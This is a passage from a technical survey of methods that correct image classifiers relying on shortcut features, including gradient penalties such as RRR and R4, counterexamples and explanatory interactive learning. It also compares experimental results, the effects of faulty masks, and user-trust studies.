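On the decoys, RRR and projected descent each leave accuracy on the worst digit at around 50%, but together they raise it to 95.8%. A possible explanation is that RRR shrinks gradients in general, while interval bounds shift the balance towards the digit. With RRR, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit half, so RRR had suppressed the response to the digit as well. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy half was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit half.

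The combination isn't very sensitive to the strength of the RRR penalty, with average accuracy between 95.6% and 96.9% for strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. But it does need a large enough range $r$, since accuracy was at least 95% for $r$ from 1 to 4 but only 58.5% at $r=0.1$.

On the leaves, adding RRR to projected descent slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The uniform background also resembles the changes these methods train on, which may favour them over RRR. With mild background noise instead, projected descent plus RRR was only one point better than RRR alone on the worst group (67.2% against 66.1%). With very strong noise, the gap was 16 points (50.8% against 34.8%).

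The Salient ImageNet test used only six classes and about 600 images, a quarter of them for testing. Still, adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy by 9 points and the combined method's by less than one point.

### Keeping the gradient small nearby

Ghitu and colleagues return to penalizing gradients but extend the penalty to the area around each training example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss for one example is

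$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le r}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

For a patient without asthma, R4 with $r=0.1$ would measure a slope of 0.54 in the asthma term at $b=0.1$, where the score has moved by only 0.028. R4 is therefore more sensitive to a nearby rise than a test of the prediction over the same range, but it can miss a rise that starts further away. The version of the asthma term built from two hidden units is flat up to 0.25, so R4 can detect its rise only if $r$ is larger than 0.25.

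The argument for R4 uses a Taylor expansion to split the effect of changing the marked features into a gradient part and a curvature part. RRR limits only the gradient part. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that if R4 keeps the marked gradient below $\delta^*$ everywhere within distance $r$, the output can change by at most $\delta^* r(1+r/2)$. In their proof, they wrongly assume that limiting the gradient also limits the curvature. For example, the slope of $\sin(100x)/100$ never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Their bound still holds, because by the mean value theorem a gradient below $\delta^*$ along the whole path already limits the change to $\delta^* r$.

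R4 also has three versions. The sampled version tries random changes to the marked features and keeps the worst one, while the adversarial version searches for the worst change with gradient steps. Both can underestimate the maximum. The certified version propagates intervals forward and backward through the network, which gives an interval for every gradient and an upper bound on the maximum.

As printed, the formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes within the range, not how large it gets. A linear model that relied on the shortcut would receive no penalty, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The guarantee therefore also requires a small gradient at the training example, as in RRR.

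Ghitu and colleagues used a Decoy MNIST with small corner swatches, so the decoy results in this table are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues.

| Training method | Decoy: average (%) | Decoy: worst group (%) | Leaves: average (%) | Leaves: worst group (%) | Salient ImageNet: accuracy (%) | Salient ImageNet: RCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.9 | 22.4 | 70.8 | 52.5 | 99.1 | 48.5 |
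| RRR | 92.2 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 95.5 | 51.6 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 93.1 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 | – | – |
| R4, sampled | 93.3 | 88.9 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 98.2 | 62.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 93.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 99.1 | 68.5 |
| R4, certified | 97.0 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | – | – |

The certified version did best on both the decoys and the leaves. On the leaves, it scored 6 points higher than interval bounds plus RRR on the worst group, but only about 2 points higher than the 80.1% that Heo and colleagues reported for that method. The sampled version was unreliable on the leaves, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs.

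The certified version was selective on the decoy images, where the possible gradients ranged about 40 times as widely on the digit as on the swatch. On the leaf images, the range was almost as narrow on the leaf (98) as on the background (89), while the uncorrected network's ranges were roughly 4,400 and 4,000. Some of the gain on the leaf images may therefore come from a smoother model overall.

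R4 also provides some evidence for Theorem 1. When Ghitu and colleagues moved weight decay away from its tuned value, the accuracy of RRR and the older interval methods on the decoys fell quickly. The certified version was trained without weight decay, and adding it made little difference.

### Computing cost and network size

Heo and colleagues timed their methods on skin-lesion photographs. Compared with ordinary training, RRR took 2.3 times as long, interval bounds 2.2 times and projected descent 4.9 times. Adding RRR raised the figures to 3.5 for interval bounds and 7.0 for projected descent. (Their text describes interval bounds as ten times faster than projected descent, which doesn't match these timings.)

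According to Ghitu and colleagues, the interval operations in certified R4 take at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. The sampled version computes another gradient for each change it tries. The adversarial version computes a gradient of a gradient at every step of its search, and training then differentiates the result again.

Interval methods take little compute on small networks but are hard to scale. On ResNet-18, Heo and colleagues ran only projected descent, with and without RRR, and Ghitu and colleagues ran only the sampled and adversarial versions of R4. Even on small networks, certified R4's worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed the number of layers from the number they had tuned it for. The network's gradients stayed stable, which suggests that the penalty had become too strong for the network to learn the task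 well.

### Replacing the marked pixels

A simpler option is to train on copies of the pictures with the marked pixels replaced, like the counterexamples that roughly matched RRR on the decoys of Friedrich and colleagues. Replacement also avoids the problem in Proposition 1, because a random pixel carries no information about the label. Adding noise only reduces that information, so in the example with 90 marked features, the noise would need a standard deviation of 9 instead of 1 to give the core feature 0.9 of the weight.

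Replacing features doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. When Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on shuffled copies to tell one cross from two, it counted correctly, but its integrated gradients still highlighted the misleading box.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, compared replacement against a gradient penalty on a ResNet-50, a larger network. They penalized the gradient of the correct class's raw score because the original RRR formula worked poorly. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes of object, and its hardest test puts each object on a background from the next class. The Waterbirds test uses only birds on the wrong background, and the camera-trap test uses animals photographed at new locations.

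| Training method | ImageNet-9, accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, accuracy (%) | Camera traps, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.5 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 48.5 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Shuffled background pixels | 53.3 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Random background | 53.0 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Adversarial background | 47.9 | 69.3 | 71.9 |

Shuffled and random backgrounds beat the gradient penalty on the first two datasets. The penalty did best on the camera traps, but the differences there are about as large as the spread between runs. The adversarial backgrounds, which resemble the approach of Heo and colleagues, did worse than no correction on Waterbirds. The one-step search that Chang and colleagues used is probably not the reason, since a longer search gave similar results. A likelier explanation is that the test backgrounds are entirely different scenes, and training against small, deliberately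 harmful changes doesn't prepare a network for those.

Ignoring the background explains only part of the higher accuracy. Shuffling also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures, from 82.0% to 83.5%. Chang and colleagues replaced each picture's background with one from the next class and measured how much the network's probability for that class rose. The rise was 10.1 points for the uncorrected network, 9.9 with the gradient penalty and 9.2 with shuffling. It was 7.4 points when they trained the network not to predict an object's class in pictures where a generative model had painted over the object. Combining these pictures with random backgrounds and the gradient penalty raised Waterbirds accuracy to 90.6%.

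Singla and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining methods when they trained ResNet-50 networks on about a million images. Accuracy with noise outside the core region was 52.0% without correction, 54.4% with a gradient penalty, 59.2% with noise added during training and 63.9% with both. They added the noise to only about half of the training batches, because adding it to every batch lowered accuracy on clean images. With both methods, accuracy on clean images was 75.0%, compared with 74.4% for the uncorrected network. The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so it probably overstates how accurate these networks would be after a real change of background.

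## Users correcting explanations during training

In most of the experiments so far, the masks existed before training began, so the annotator had to know in advance which shortcuts a model might learn. Explanatory interactive learning collects corrections during training instead, from a user who can see what the current model relies on. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced the approach together with a first method, CAIPI. (The name is a joke about LIME, since caipirinhas contain limes.)

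### The loop

Training starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. After fitting a first model, the system repeats these steps:

1. It selects an example from the pool.
2. The model predicts the label.
3. An explainer computes which parts of the example contributed to the prediction.
4. The user looks at the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects whatever is wrong.
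5. The system converts the correction into a mask for an explanation penalty or into new training examples.
6. It retrains the model and starts again, until the user is satisfied or the budget runs out.

Active learning, an older technique for reducing the number of labels needed, also selects examples and retrains the model in rounds. It usually picks the examples the model is least certain about, and the user labels them without seeing the model's predictions or explanations.

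The difference between active learning and explanatory interactive learning matters when the model gives the right answer for a wrong reason. Suppose a network recognises a 7 by the grey swatch in the corner. In active learning, the user confirms that the picture shows a 7, which gives the network one more example in which the swatch predicts the label. In explanatory interactive learning, the user can also mark the swatch as irrelevant. If the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting ask only for the correct label, because they assume that the explanation must be wrong too. This is a simplification, since a network can mistake a sloppy 7 for a 1 while relying only on the shape of the digit.

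Selecting the examples a model is uncertain about works poorly for correcting explanations. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to be confident wherever the shortcut is present, so users may rarely see the examples that most need their attention. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) describe a related problem they call narrative bias, in which examples chosen by the system can give the user too favourable a picture of the model. They propose showing the user a summary of the model's overall behaviour and letting the user pick the examples, though they tested this only with simulated users.

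### CAIPI and counterexamples

In CAIPI, the user marks the components (words or image patches) that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. For each marked component, the system adds $c$ copies of the example with that component changed and the label kept the same.

In the Decoy MNIST training data, every 7 has a swatch of shade 80. If the network classifies one of these images correctly but LIME highlights the swatch, the user can mark the swatch as irrelevant. With $c=3$, CAIPI might then add copies with shades 30, 130 and 230, all labelled 7. In the training data, those shades go with 9, 5 and 1, so a network that still relies on the swatch will classify the last copy as a 1. If it assigns "7" a probability of only 0.01, the cross-entropy on that copy is 4.6, and the network can reduce this loss by using the shape of the digit.

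The choice of new values matters. Teso and Kersting list random values, fixed alternatives, and values copied from other training examples of the same class. Copying from the same class would do little to stop the model from relying on the asthma column, because asthma would remain as common among the survivors.

Why does adding examples have a similar effect to constraining the model? Teso and Kersting explain it with a linear support vector machine, which picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Suppose there is a single positive example, (1, 1), with the second feature marked, and no intercept. The smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the marked feature counts as much as the core feature. Now add two copies with the marked feature changed to −1 and 3:

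$$w_1 - w_2 \ge 1,\qquad w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (1, 0). Both conditions then hold with equality, and subtracting one from the other gives $4w_2=0$, which is the constraint the user wanted. But if the copies had the values 2 and 3 instead, the old weights (0.5, 0.5) would already satisfy both conditions and would not change.

An explanation penalty limits the model's slope at the original example, while counterexamples specify what the model should predict at other values of the marked feature. Counterexamples can therefore correct the zero-slope asthma term that RRR can't detect, as long as one of the copies flips the asthma entry. They also work with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. The explainer can be slow or non-differentiable because it only has to inform the user. However, counterexamples enlarge the training set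 and require sensible replacement values.

On clothing pictures with swatches, the two approaches did about equally well. Teso and Kersting's network had a test accuracy of 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one counterexample per training picture, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. RRR reached 85.3%. The experiment involved no interaction, since the system received perfect corrections for every training picture at once. Adding five counterexamples per picture also made the training set six times as large.

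The effect of corrections also depends on the model. On the Toy Color pictures, where two rules fit the labels equally well, Teso and Kersting tried to steer support vector machines towards one rule or the other. Corrections had little effect on a standard machine, which tends to spread its weight over many features, but clearly moved one that favours using few features towards the chosen rule. In a third test, on the atheism and Christianity posts, corrections improved the match between LIME's explanations and the relevant words, though a feature-selection algorithm, rather than a person, had chosen those words.

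### Diseased sugar beet leaves

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* applies explanatory interactive learning to a real scientific problem, detecting Cercospora leaf spot in sugar beet. The team cut discs 2 cm wide from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them on five consecutive days. The resulting 2,410 images included 504 of healthy tissue. The camera was hyperspectral, recording many narrow bands of wavelengths from 380 to 1010 nanometres, well beyond visible light. One network used these data, and a second used only three bands, corresponding to an ordinary colour photograph.

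The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 99% and the colour network 89%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.) The team found 99% suspicious, since only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped similar maps together. For healthy discs, the hyperspectral network relied on large areas of the leaf. For infected discs, it relied on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected discs reflected light differently.

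A plant biologist looked at the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Software applied this rule to every image, producing masks with ones everywhere outside the leaf. The team then retrained the networks from the same starting weights, using RRR-G, which acts on the last convolutional layer. The paper describes the interaction as simulated, which is fair because the expert made a real judgement but did so only once, not for each image.

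No test images without the shortcut existed, so the team made some by filling the background with a uniform colour.

| Test images | Hyperspectral network, no correction (%) | Hyperspectral network, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Background filled with the average background colour | 81 | 87 |
| Background filled with the average colour of whole images | 50 | 82 |

The uncorrected network fell to chance with the second fill, while the corrected one stayed at 82%, which is good evidence that the correction changed what the network relied on. The corrected network may still rely on the background to some extent, because it lost 8 and 13 points when the background changed. Some of that loss may come from the unnatural look of a flat background, and some from information about the agar that leaks into the cells over the leaf.

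The explanations improved as well. For infected discs, the corrected network's maps highlighted small areas of the leaf, including the disease spots that the first network had mostly ignored. The corrected network could still identify infected discs without visible spots. But the maps are weaker evidence than the changed backgrounds, because the penalty acts on the same layer as the maps, and the team chose the penalty's strength ($\lambda_1=20$) by looking at them.

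The colour network was a partial failure. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but it kept using the background, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 1000 gave acceptable maps in all five training runs. The team attributes this to the colour network's lack of wavelengths outside the visible range, which the hyperspectral network mainly uses to assess the leaf. Without them, the colour network has less information to use in place of the agar when the penalty is applied.

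### Recent methods, mostly with simulated users

Researchers usually replace the user with stored masks, which makes experiments easier to run and repeat. In *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026) object that many methods for images collect all the annotations before training and so make no use of what the model is doing. In their method, the expert places a few points during training wherever the current explanation highlights something irrelevant, and the system estimates the relevant evidence from these points. With a simulated expert, the method matched or exceeded methods that had the complete correct annotations, with fewer interactions. A simulated expert never misplaces a point, so the reduction in interactions could be smaller with real people.

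In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid of the two on 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female. They used stored outlines of the people as the user's corrections, marking everything outside each outline. In each round the system selected five photographs, either ones with uncertain predictions or ones classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. CAIPI then added one, three or five copies of each with a distorted background. The hybrid trained on such copies and also applied the RRR penalty.

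The table gives some of the results, with Grad-CAM as the explainer throughout.

| Method | Photographs selected | Copies of each | Accuracy (%) | Share of attribution on background (%) | Women's share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 74.6 | 74 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI | uncertain | 1 | 75.4 | 70 | 52.8 |
| CAIPI | uncertain | 5 | 71.2 | 82 | 48.7 |
| CAIPI | confident | 1 | 72.9 | 71 | 54.0 |
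| CAIPI | confident | 5 | 66.1 | 58 | 52.0 |
| RRR | uncertain | – | 68.4 | 69 | 54.2 |
| RRR | confident | – | 71.1 | 67 | 52.6 |
| Hybrid | uncertain | 1 | 70.0 | 66 | 54.5 |
| Hybrid | confident | 1 | 73.3 | 51 | 52.9 |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that examples the model is confident about are more useful than uncertain ones, the opposite of the usual advice in active learning. This makes sense if the model is usually confident when it is right for the wrong reasons. The results for explanations largely support their conclusion. With five copies per photograph, CAIPI lowered the background's share of attribution when it used confident examples and raised it when it used uncertain ones. Confident examples led to better accuracy with RRR and the hybrid but worse accuracy with CAIPI.

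The claims about accuracy and fairness are much weaker. CAIPI's one gain in accuracy, from 74.6% to 75.4%, is about two photographs if the test set had 257, as the paper states. The gain may be a single photograph, because the accuracies for CAIPI and the uncorrected network are all exact multiples of 1/118, and the stated sizes of the three data splits leave 118 photographs unaccounted for. The paper also counts a more even split of errors between men and women as an improvement, citing CAIPI with five copies of confident examples. But that network made many more errors overall, and misclassified women rose from about 14% of the test photographs before the correction to 18% after it.

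The experiment also had no test set in which the background shortcut failed, so the only evidence that the networks relied less on the background comes from attributions. The outlines include people's clothes, so the corrections could not discourage the networks from judging gender by clothing.

Teachers can also give feedback by judging altered pictures instead of marking regions. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use a generative model to alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the feature that should decide the class has changed. If a classifier of smiling faces switches its answer because a copyright tag has faded, the teacher rejects the change, and the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. This can correct shortcuts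 that no mask can isolate. In one dataset, the classifier had to tell two stages of ovarian follicles apart by their layers of cells, and the shortcut was the follicle's size. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best competing method.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A developer would rarely have such data. On one simple synthetic dataset, Bender and colleagues also tried a human, stored masks and random answers as the teacher. The human and the masks both improved the classifier, while the random answers reduced it to chance performance, so the gain came from the content of the feedback and not just from the extra pictures.

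### Experiments with real users

That human teacher and the crowd workers who deleted words from the newsgroup classifier are among the few real people whose corrections changed a real model. In most experiments with real users, the model is fictitious, so the results are about people's trust and the quality of their feedback.

Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a system that was supposedly learning to classify 3-by-3-pixel images. The students knew the correct rule, which was that the two top corners had to be white. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the rule. With explanations that settled on the correct pixels, 65% believed it, compared with 12% when the explanations never did, although the predictions were the same each time.

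A larger version of this study accompanied the sugar beet experiments. The 106 participants each saw 30 pictures while the system's accuracy rose to 100%. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and one saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule. In the first two groups, trust that the system had learned the rule rose with accuracy. It did not rise significantly in the third group, which also had the lowest overall trust. Overall trust was not significantly higher with correct explanations than with none. The participants did not correct the system. They also knew the exact rule, which makes a wrong explanation easy to recognise.

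Making corrections can lower trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces, with errors in 18 of them. Some participants only said whether each result was correct. Others also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. The people who fixed boxes trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback.

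The team's follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), tests the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of believing that it is learning. The belief made no significant difference, but correcting boxes again lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In two further experiments, people adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, which did not lower either. The researchers attribute the difference to subjectivity, because a misplaced box is plainly an error, while choosing relevant words feels more like adapting the system to one's own view. Marking a shortcut could resemble either task, since a grey swatch is plainly irrelevant to a digit, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a word is evidence of a topic.

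The order of the examples may also affect users' corrections. If the first few explanations are good, for instance, a user may stop checking the rest. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026). Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture the system had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

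In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 pictures, and the system's box was correct in 60% of them. Depending on the group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed the same. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback. On average, people's boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups. Trust ratings were also similar, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. Order had the clearest effect on difficult pictures where the system's box was wrong. People who had seen many errors early on placed boxes that overlapped the system's box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups, so they deferred to it slightly less.

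The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a fake system update between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Feedback in the second session covered 78% of the face in every group, and neither trust nor agreement with the system depended on how many boxes had been correct in the first. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

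The order of examples therefore seems to be a minor problem, and shuffling them within a session should reduce it further. Imprecise corrections may matter more. In the first experiment, when the system's box was wrong, the boxes people drew covered only 69% of the face. The blur and the time limit made the task harder than ordinary annotation, but a simulated user with stored masks would have covered 100%.

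## How many masks are needed and what wrong masks do

The number of masks people have to draw and the effect of imprecise ones both depend on the training method.

### A few dozen masks can be enough

In most of the decoy experiments, all 60,000 training pictures had a mask, far more than anyone would draw by hand. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks with each method using masks for only a random subset of the pictures, and varied the size of the subset. Accuracy rose with the number of masks, but a tiny fraction of the 60,000 was enough to correct the network. Counterexamples needed the most masks, while RRR needed only a few dozen, about as many as the 50 that were enough on Toy Color.

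This is probably because three dozen masks give only three dozen counterexamples, while the swatch still predicts the label in 60,000 pictures. A network could get all of the counterexamples wrong and its average loss would barely change. With an explanation penalty, a developer can make a few masks count for more by raising the penalty's strength. A few dozen masks are also enough to show the swatch in all four corners and most of its ten shades. A dataset with many different shortcuts would presumably need masks for each.

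### Fewer masks or less weight decay

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4, their method for keeping gradients small around each example, works with masks on just 20% of the training examples in Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, which contains skin-lesion pictures with a coloured patch in the corner. When they shrank the training set but kept the same proportion of masks, the certified version of R4 lost less than 10 points on either dataset, while RRR performed poorly. When they kept all the Decoy MNIST examples and removed only masks, worst-group accuracy fell quickly for RRR and for training with interval bounds, but held up for certified R4 until no masks were left.

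The second comparison is confounded because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion whenever they removed masks. They did this because, in an earlier run with weight decay fixed at its tuned value, the share of masks had made almost no difference to any method that used weight decay. The steep decline of RRR may therefore be due to the weaker weight decay rather than the missing masks.

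The earlier run is more worrying because it suggests that on Decoy MNIST, weight decay produces much of the benefit that researchers credit to the masks, a possibility Ghitu and colleagues raise themselves. Certified R4, which needs no weight decay, is the clearest exception, since its accuracy collapsed when they removed every mask. On Decoy DERM, which is harder, most methods lost a little accuracy as masks were removed.

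### Masks that are too small, too large or in the wrong place

Friedrich and colleagues also tested three kinds of faulty mask. An incomplete mask covers half of the correct region. An arbitrary mask is a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where it touches neither the swatch nor the digit. An empty mask marks nothing. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an uncorrected network (78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing).

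| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: empty | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 | +0.5 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 | +1.4 |
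| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +3.5 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 | +6.0 |
| HINT, squared error | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

On the digits, incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones for four of the six methods. Friedrich and colleagues overstate this when they describe the two as nearly on par for all methods. RRR-G loses about half of its gain, and on the clothing RRR loses 7 points and RBR loses 13. Incomplete masks hurt counterexamples most, because the half of the swatch left in the picture still has the shade that reveals the label.

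Ghitu and colleagues distorted the masks for R4 in four ways. Shrinking them had little effect. Enlarging them did the most damage, because an enlarged mask also covers part of the object and so discourages the network from using core features. Shifting masks slightly or moving them far away also hurt, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. They conclude that practitioners should worry more about the quality of masks than their number. For an explanation penalty, it's safer to mark too little than too much, whereas with counterexamples it's important to cover the whole shortcut.

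### What a gain from meaningless marks reveals

The arbitrary masks correctly mark patches of empty margin as irrelevant to the digit, but they give the network no information about the swatch. They should therefore leave the network's accuracy roughly unchanged, and with RRR and counterexamples they do.

With CDEP, arbitrary masks raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points (with a standard deviation of 1.7 between runs), and correct masks raised it by 18.2. An explanation penalty can improve a model through the information in the masks or through some general effect on training, as weight decay does. Arbitrary masks keep only the general effect, so the difference between the two gains estimates how much the annotation contributed. For CDEP, this difference is 0.4 points on the digits, which is well within the noise, and about 6 points on the clothing. For RRR, it is about 17 points on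 the digits and about 30 on the clothing.

CDEP improved the network, but on the digits the result would have been the same wherever the user drew the mask, so the user had no real control over what the network learned. The cause of this general effect isn't clear, though Friedrich and colleagues set the strength of the penalty to 1,000,000. They count CDEP's gains from empty masks as a further warning sign, but those gains are weak evidence because they were smaller than the spread between runs.

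RBR has the opposite problem. It loses an average of 22.1 points on the digits, with a standard deviation of 39.6, about what we would expect if two of the five runs collapsed to guessing and the others did fairly well. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse. A careless annotator could therefore do more harm with RBR than with the other methods.

### Random marks in visual question answering

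In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the same kind of control on visual question answering (VQA) models, which answer questions about pictures. They tested both HINT, with its original ranking loss, and self-critical reasoning (SCR), which penalises a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, where the common answers change at test time.

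Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with inverted marks, which present the irrelevant regions as important, and with random marks. They drew the random marks once in one version and redrew them for every pass through the data in another.

| Marks used in training | HINT, VQA-CP (%) | SCR, VQA-CP (%) | HINT, ordinary data (%) | SCR, ordinary data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
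| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP the marks made no difference. Models trained on human marks and models trained on meaningless ones also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% of the test questions.

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that both methods interfere with learning in general. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. A model that fits the training data less well also learns less about which answers are common there. This helps on VQA-CP but hurts on ordinary data, where accuracy fell. To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the marks and added a loss term that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one. With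 this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

Models trained on human marks more often relied on a relevant region when they answered correctly, but HINT did so for only 30% of its correct answers and SCR for 20%. HINT also lost 1 to 2 fewer points on ordinary data with human marks than with meaningless ones.

Two later papers defend the use of marks. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) uses the same marks to align the model's attributions with the human marks and to penalise attribution on unimportant regions. It also trains the model to answer correctly when only the important regions are visible and to be undecided when only the unimportant ones are. This improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on a test set with shifted answers. Unlike the gains from HINT and SCR, the improvement did not appear with random marks.

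In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) blame flawed data. These models work from a list of objects found by a detector, not directly from the picture, and software attaches each human mark to whatever detected object overlaps it. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a dog, a correct mark on the cow teaches the model to answer "cow" from an object labelled "dog". In their data, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them, and more than half of the objects that the software marked as relevant were irrelevant.

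Reich and Schultz then repaired the training data by correcting wrong objects and adding missing ones. They tested on questions with shifted answers for which the detector had found everything needed. The repair alone raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5%. It also increased VisFIS's gain from 1.7 points to 6.3 and turned HINT's 1.1-point loss into a 1.6-point gain. Attaching marks to the repaired data by location alone cut VisFIS's accuracy from 68.8% to 66.4%, so it does matter whether the marks are correct.

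This is a fair defence of marks in general, but it offers little support for HINT, whose gain remained small even with nearly perfect data. The repair also required a complete list of the objects in each picture, which few datasets have. Given the dispute, an inexpensive precaution is to run every method once with random marks before paying for real ones.

### Producing masks in bulk

If a few dozen masks are enough, someone can draw them by hand in an afternoon. Larger numbers require a shortcut. Heo and colleagues note that software can produce the masks when the irrelevant feature occurs systematically or is easy to recognise. The biologist's single rule for the sugar beet images is an example.

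Drawing boxes instead of full outlines also saves effort, and the experiments with faulty masks suggest when boxes are safe. A box around a bird includes some background, so a mask of everything outside the box is slightly too small, which does little harm. A box around a watermark that lies across a dog also covers part of the dog, which is the harmful kind of error. Segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to an object or the background, can draw full outlines after learning from human examples, as in the Waterbirds experiments on early and late masking. Researchers have also used masks proposed by vision-language models and recordings of where people look.

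Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, built the first, smaller version of the dataset, in which people label network units instead of outlining objects. They started with a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, because the units in its last hidden layer tend to respond to things people can recognise, such as a bird's head or water. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the highest products.
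2. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a unit most, with heat maps and with versions of the images altered to excite the unit further. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, to another object or to the background.
3. Five workers judged each unit. If most of them chose the main object, the unit counted as core, and otherwise as spurious.
4. For each unit, the 65 images of the class with the highest activation received the unit's activation map as a mask.

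The 232 classes required 1,160 judgements about units, which identified 160 as spurious. The process produced masks for 52,521 images. To check that a label carried over from five images to 65, Singla and Feizi showed workers the most and least strongly activated images in each spurious group. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing.

The workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour at 45 seconds per task. Five answers for each of 1,160 units would cost $580, or about one cent per image, before the checks. However, the paper also reports 205 workers averaging 5.66 tasks each, which is only 1,160 answers in total, so the actual cost may have been lower. At five answers per unit and the same pay, labelling the 5,000 units behind the later version, which has over a million masks, would cost $2,500.

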